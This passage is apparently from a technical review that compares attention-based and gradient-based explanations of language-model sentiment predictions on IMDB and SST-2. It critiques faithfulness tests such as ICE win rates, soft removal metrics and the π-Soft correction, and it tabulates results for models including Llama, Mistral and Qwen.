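A win rate of 92% on a single text is weaker evidence than it seems. The paper's significance test adds 1 to the number of random selections that do at least as well and divides by 51, which gives p = (4 + 1)/51 = 0.098. Averaging over many texts gives stronger evidence.

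In a test on Llama 3.1, the gradient ranked "a" first in this sentence and beat none of the random selections. It also beat none of them in three other short film-review sentences, where it ranked "a" first twice and "uses" first once. Basu and Chakraborty picked these four as clear failures, so they don't show how often this happens.

The attention score in ICE is an average over all layers and heads. The paper doesn't define its gradient score, so it's unclear whether the gradient results are for plain gradient saliency or input times gradient.

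### Win rates on IMDB

The table gives the win rates on IMDB as percentages. Each model classified 500 reviews, cut off after 512 tokens. The last column uses a second removal method, which replaces words with tokens from other reviews.

| Model | Attention, deletion | Gradient, deletion | Attention, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) | 44.0 | 42.6 | 38.3 |
| LFM2 (2.6 billion) | 50.3 | 54.0 | 49.4 |
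| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 71.3 | 68.6 | 91.8 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 52.5 | 47.4 | 75.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 94.9 | 91.4 | 96.3 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 83.8 | 78.4 | 89.8 |
| DeepSeek (7 billion) | 84.6 | 70.2 | 80.5 |

Under deletion, attention scores higher than the gradient in all of the seven models but LFM2. Most of the leads are small. The 95% confidence interval for Qwen's attention score runs from 92.1% to 97.7%, so a lead of one or two points is weak evidence that attention is better. DeepSeek's lead of 14.4 points is stronger evidence. On the short sentences of SST-2, attention leads in all seven models, by 3.6 to 21.7 points.

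The results differ far more between models than between methods. For GPT-2, neither method beat random selection, and for LFM2, both performed close to random selection. Basu and Chakraborty nevertheless advise that either method works for long texts.

Of 56 settings, covering four English data sets, seven models and two methods, 18 had a win rate below 50% under deletion. Fourteen of the 18 used the gradient and four used attention. Basu and Chakraborty call all 18 "anti-faithful", but nine are within five points of 50%, and some of their confidence intervals extend about five points on each side. Only three of the 18 are IMDB results.

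Which of the two methods ranks higher can also depend on the type of model. When Basu and Chakraborty applied their test to BERT-base on IMDB, the gradient was significantly better than random on 57.4% of reviews and attention on 33.2%.

### Deleting words or replacing them

Deleting four fifths of a review leaves a list of disconnected words. Replacement keeps the original length by filling the gaps with tokens from other examples, excluding a list of tokens that indicate the label. In the illustration, the text becomes "gorgeous a seductive an". The probability falls to 0.61, the score to 0.39 and the win rate to 68%, although the explanation is the same. The paper calls this result only "weakly faithful", even though its threshold for "faithful" is 60%.

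Basu and Chakraborty use a win rate of 55% as the threshold for positive evidence. Changing the removal method moved attention's win rate across that threshold in five of 28 settings. The largest change was on a logical-inference task, where Llama 3.2's win rate fell from 86.4% to 42.6%. On IMDB, Llama 3.1's win rate rose from 52.5% to 75.3%.

On IMDB, attention had a higher win rate with replacement than with deletion in four of the seven models, whereas on short texts its win rate tended to be higher with deletion. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deletion damages long reviews more. It damages the random selections equally, so this doesn't directly favour attention or random selection. But if the damage makes the model give nearly the same output for every selection, it could hide a real advantage and push the win rate towards 50%.

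Replacing tokens also has a weakness, because the new tokens may express an opinion. Basu and Chakraborty checked their lists of excluded tokens on three data sets, which did not include IMDB, and found that the lists missed few such tokens.

Masking, the usual choice for BERT, worked badly on decoders. In a test on 100 SST-2 sentences with GPT-2, deleting words gave win rates of 59.8% for attention and 52.8% for the gradient. Replacing the words with an unknown-word token instead lowered the rates to 12.9% for attention and 22.0% for the gradient, reversing their order. GPT-2 was not trained to treat such a token as a gap, and Basu and Chakraborty exclude masking from their main comparison because it produced degenerate outputs.

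The wording of the prompt can also change how faithful an explanation appears. With three different prompts for IMDB, attention's win rate on GPT-2 was 60.2%, 34.8% and 75.4%. The gradient's win rate was within 2.1 points of attention's each time, so the prompt mattered much more than the choice of method. GPT-2's accuracy with these prompts was only 42%, 2% and 20%, so the model being explained could hardly do the task.

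### Soft removal and its correction

Deletion and replacement require a cut-off, such as the top 20% of tokens. In 2023, Zhao and Aletras proposed a soft version that uses the whole range of scores, and Zhao and Shan adapted it to generative models the following year. Each token's score s_i must lie between 0 and 1, and the test keeps the token's embedding with probability s_i and sets it to zero otherwise. To measure comprehensiveness, the test instead keeps each embedding with probability 1 − s_i, so it usually removes high-scoring tokens.

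Zhao and Shan's version compares the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens before and after removal. It uses the Hellinger distance H, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common:

soft comprehensiveness = H(full, high-scoring tokens removed) / H(full, all zero)

soft sufficiency = max(0, 1 − H(full, high-scoring tokens kept) / H(full, all zero))

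Higher values are better for both. Because the distance covers the whole vocabulary, it also counts changes that have nothing to do with sentiment. If a damaged prompt makes the model begin its answer with "The" instead of "Positive", the distance rises even if the model would still call the review positive.

Huang and Chan found that the soft metrics favor methods that assign higher importance scores overall. The expected number of tokens kept is the sum of these scores, so a method with a higher average keeps more of the review. On IMDB with Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average and got a soft sufficiency of 0.132, compared with 21 words and 0.087 for plain gradient saliency, and 17 words and 0.052 for attention. Random scores seemed best of the three only because they kept more of the text.

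Their correction, π-Soft, raises every score to a power α, chosen separately for each method and text so that the average score equals a target π:

(1/m) Σ_i s_i^α = π

where m is the number of tokens. Suppose one method gives four tokens scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them the squares of those numbers, 0.81, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01. The old test keeps 1.8 tokens on average for the first method and 1.16 for the second. With a target of 0.45, the first method's scores stay as they are and the second's get a power of ½, so both methods end up with the same scores and the same result.

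Huang and Chan repeat this for targets from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random draws per target, and report the area under the resulting curve. The corrected test still depends on the spacing of the scores as well as their order. It also requires non-negative scores, so a signed method must first rescale or discard the negative scores that represent evidence against the label.

### Attention against gradients in Llama and Mistral

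The next table combines Huang and Chan's IMDB results for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters, using 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews. The first two columns are the corrected soft scores. The next two measure label flips when the test removes tokens from the highest score down (deletion, where higher is better) or restores them in that order (insertion, where lower is better). The last column is the time to explain one review.

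| Method | Soft comprehensiveness, 70B | Soft sufficiency, 70B | Deletion, 8B | Insertion, 8B | Seconds, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.182 | 0.707 | 0.177 | 0.172 | not given |
| Attention, last layer | 0.211 | 0.735 | 0.257 | 0.085 | 0.31 |
| Plain gradient saliency | 0.165 | 0.704 | 0.168 | 0.136 | 0.63 |
| Input times gradient | 0.170 | 0.698 | 0.193 | 0.129 | 0.63 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.185 | 0.745 | 0.169 | 0.128 | 6.45 |
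| Value Zeroing | 0.188 | 0.721 | 0.262 | 0.083 | 45.20 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.207 | 0.715 | 0.215 | 0.134 | 0.32 |

Attention did better than both simple gradient methods on every measure. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, those two methods were worse than random on both soft scores. Integrated gradients had the best soft sufficiency there, but its comprehensiveness was close to random. Huang and Chan stored this model's weights with only 4 bits each to fit it on one graphics card, so these results are for a compressed model.

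In the 8-billion-parameter model, plain gradient saliency was slightly worse than random at deletion but clearly better at insertion. Its top-ranked words were apparently enough to restore the label, but deleting them left enough evidence in the other words to keep it. This redundancy alone does not explain the poor deletion score, because deleting the words ranked highest by attention flipped far more labels on the same reviews. The flip results for Mistral were similar, with deletion scores of 0.272 for attention, 0.190 for plain gradient saliency and 0.189 for random.

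The soft scores for the two smaller models, Llama and Mistral, are less consistent. Attention had better sufficiency than all three gradient methods in both models. Its comprehensiveness was also better than theirs in one model, at 0.433 against 0.399 for plain saliency and 0.402 for input times gradient. In the other model, attention scored 0.463, below 0.489 for plain saliency and 0.496 for input times gradient. The random scores were 0.412 and 0.420.

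The curves for SST-2 with Llama show that most methods beat random only when the test kept roughly half the tokens or more, a pattern that is not visible in the totals. The scores therefore give little support for the few highlighted words that someone reading a heat-map usually looks at. Huang and Chan don't know whether the top words are in the wrong order or the model needs more context to do the task.

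They also tested the smaller models with the attention weights frozen at their values for the full text, so that zeroing a word removed its contribution without redirecting attention. In one model, attention still had higher soft scores than plain saliency and input times gradient on IMDB, but in the other it scored slightly lower than both. Attention's lead therefore depends partly on whether the model can redistribute its attention after a word is removed.

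Value Zeroing directly measures the effect of zeroing token representations, which requires many forward passes. It did about as well as attention in the 8-billion-parameter Llama but took almost 150 times as long. Integrated gradients, with only 16 steps, took about ten times as long as plain gradient saliency.

### Does the gradient still improve attention?

Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own method. It takes the gradient w of the answer's logit with respect to an attention layer's output, and the vector v_i that token i contributes to that output. The token's score is

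max(0, λ_i (w · v_i))

where λ_i is normally the attention weight. The layer's output is Σ_i λ_i v_i, so w · v_i is exactly the attention gradient. With the real attention weights, this is attention times gradient with negative products set to zero. The main version replaces each weight with a rescaled similarity between positions, which spreads the scores more evenly.

Multiplying attention by its gradient greatly improved the removal scores on BERT, but it didn't help on the large language models. With the real attention weights, it lowered the deletion score on IMDB from 0.257 for attention alone to 0.252 on Llama, and from 0.272 to 0.227 on Mistral. Insertion scores also got worse, rising from 0.085 to 0.102 on Llama and from 0.086 to 0.127 on Mistral.

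The main version of Grad-ELLM had the highest average soft comprehensiveness over five data sets in all three models. But on IMDB, attention had a better soft score than Grad-ELLM in five of six comparisons. Grad-ELLM had an advantage because Huang and Chan tuned the number of layers it used, while the attention baseline always used the last layer. They tried up to 32 layers and selected the best number for each data set and model using the same soft scores that they report.

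Given these figures, attention times gradient needs a separate test on language models before anyone relies on it there, despite its large lead on BERT. It may still be useful for decoders, since averaging all layers, for example, might give a different result.

### Another test with shorter reviews

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, also compared attention with gradients on IMDB. They used 1,000 reviews of 200 to 500 characters, well below the average length. They zeroed the embeddings of review tokens, left the instruction intact, and measured the probability of the correct answer with the top-ranked tokens removed and with only those tokens kept. The table gives the area under the curve for keeping tokens minus the area under the curve for removing them, so higher is better.

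| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.5 | −1.2 |
| Attention, last layer | 11.9 | 1.1 |
| Attention, mean of all layers | 11.5 | 31.9 |
| Attention rollout | 7.1 | −27.8 |
| Gradient | 0.1 | 8.7 |
| Input times gradient | 1.7 | −18.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.1 | 15.9 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP) | 30.2 | 26.3 |

In Llama 3.1, attention again beat the two simple gradient methods, which were close to random. In Llama 2, the choice of layers mattered more than the choice between attention and gradients, so claims that attention works in language models need to specify the layers. Averaging attention over all layers gave the best result in the column, while attention from the last layer did worse than the gradient. Rollout did far worse than random.

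Normalisation may again explain the poor results for input times gradient. On 200 factual prompts, Jantsch and colleagues found that the sum of the method's scores differed from the answer's logit by about 101% of the logit's value on average. An error of this size would be expected if the scores nearly cancelled out.

LTP, their own method, corrects the backward pass and then takes the dot product of the result with the token's embedding. Unlike Ali and colleagues' correction of BERT's gradients, it keeps a word's influence on the attention weights, but gives that influence half the total weight. In a separate test on IMDB with Llama 3.1, this weighting scored 38.3, against 28.4 when the attention weights were treated as constant. Even the lower score is better than every attention and ordinary gradient score in the Llama 3.1 column, so the problem seems to be the usual backward pass rather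 than gradients themselves.

This is another method tested by its inventors, and the results come from a single run. The same balanced setting scores 30.2 in the main table and 38.3 in the separate test, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The paper also claims that LTP is consistently the most faithful method, although averaged attention beat it on IMDB with Llama 2.

### From IMDB to Amazon and Yelp

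The three studies mostly favour attention over simple gradients on IMDB, but they are less comparable than they appear. ICE evaluates only the tokens kept, at a single cut-off, and doesn't define its gradient score. It also truncates long reviews, which can remove a closing verdict such as "8/10" from the model's input. Huang and Chan vary the share of tokens kept and use the last layer's attention. Jantsch and colleagues test much shorter reviews and explain the correct answer rather than the predicted one.

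None of the three used Amazon or Yelp reviews. Five-star Amazon reviews average 73 words, which is longer than SST-2's sentences and shorter than IMDB's reviews, and ICE found that attention's lead and the effect of the removal method both varied with length. Star ratings would also change which output needs explaining, because explaining the logit of "4" alone doesn't show why the model chose four stars rather than five.
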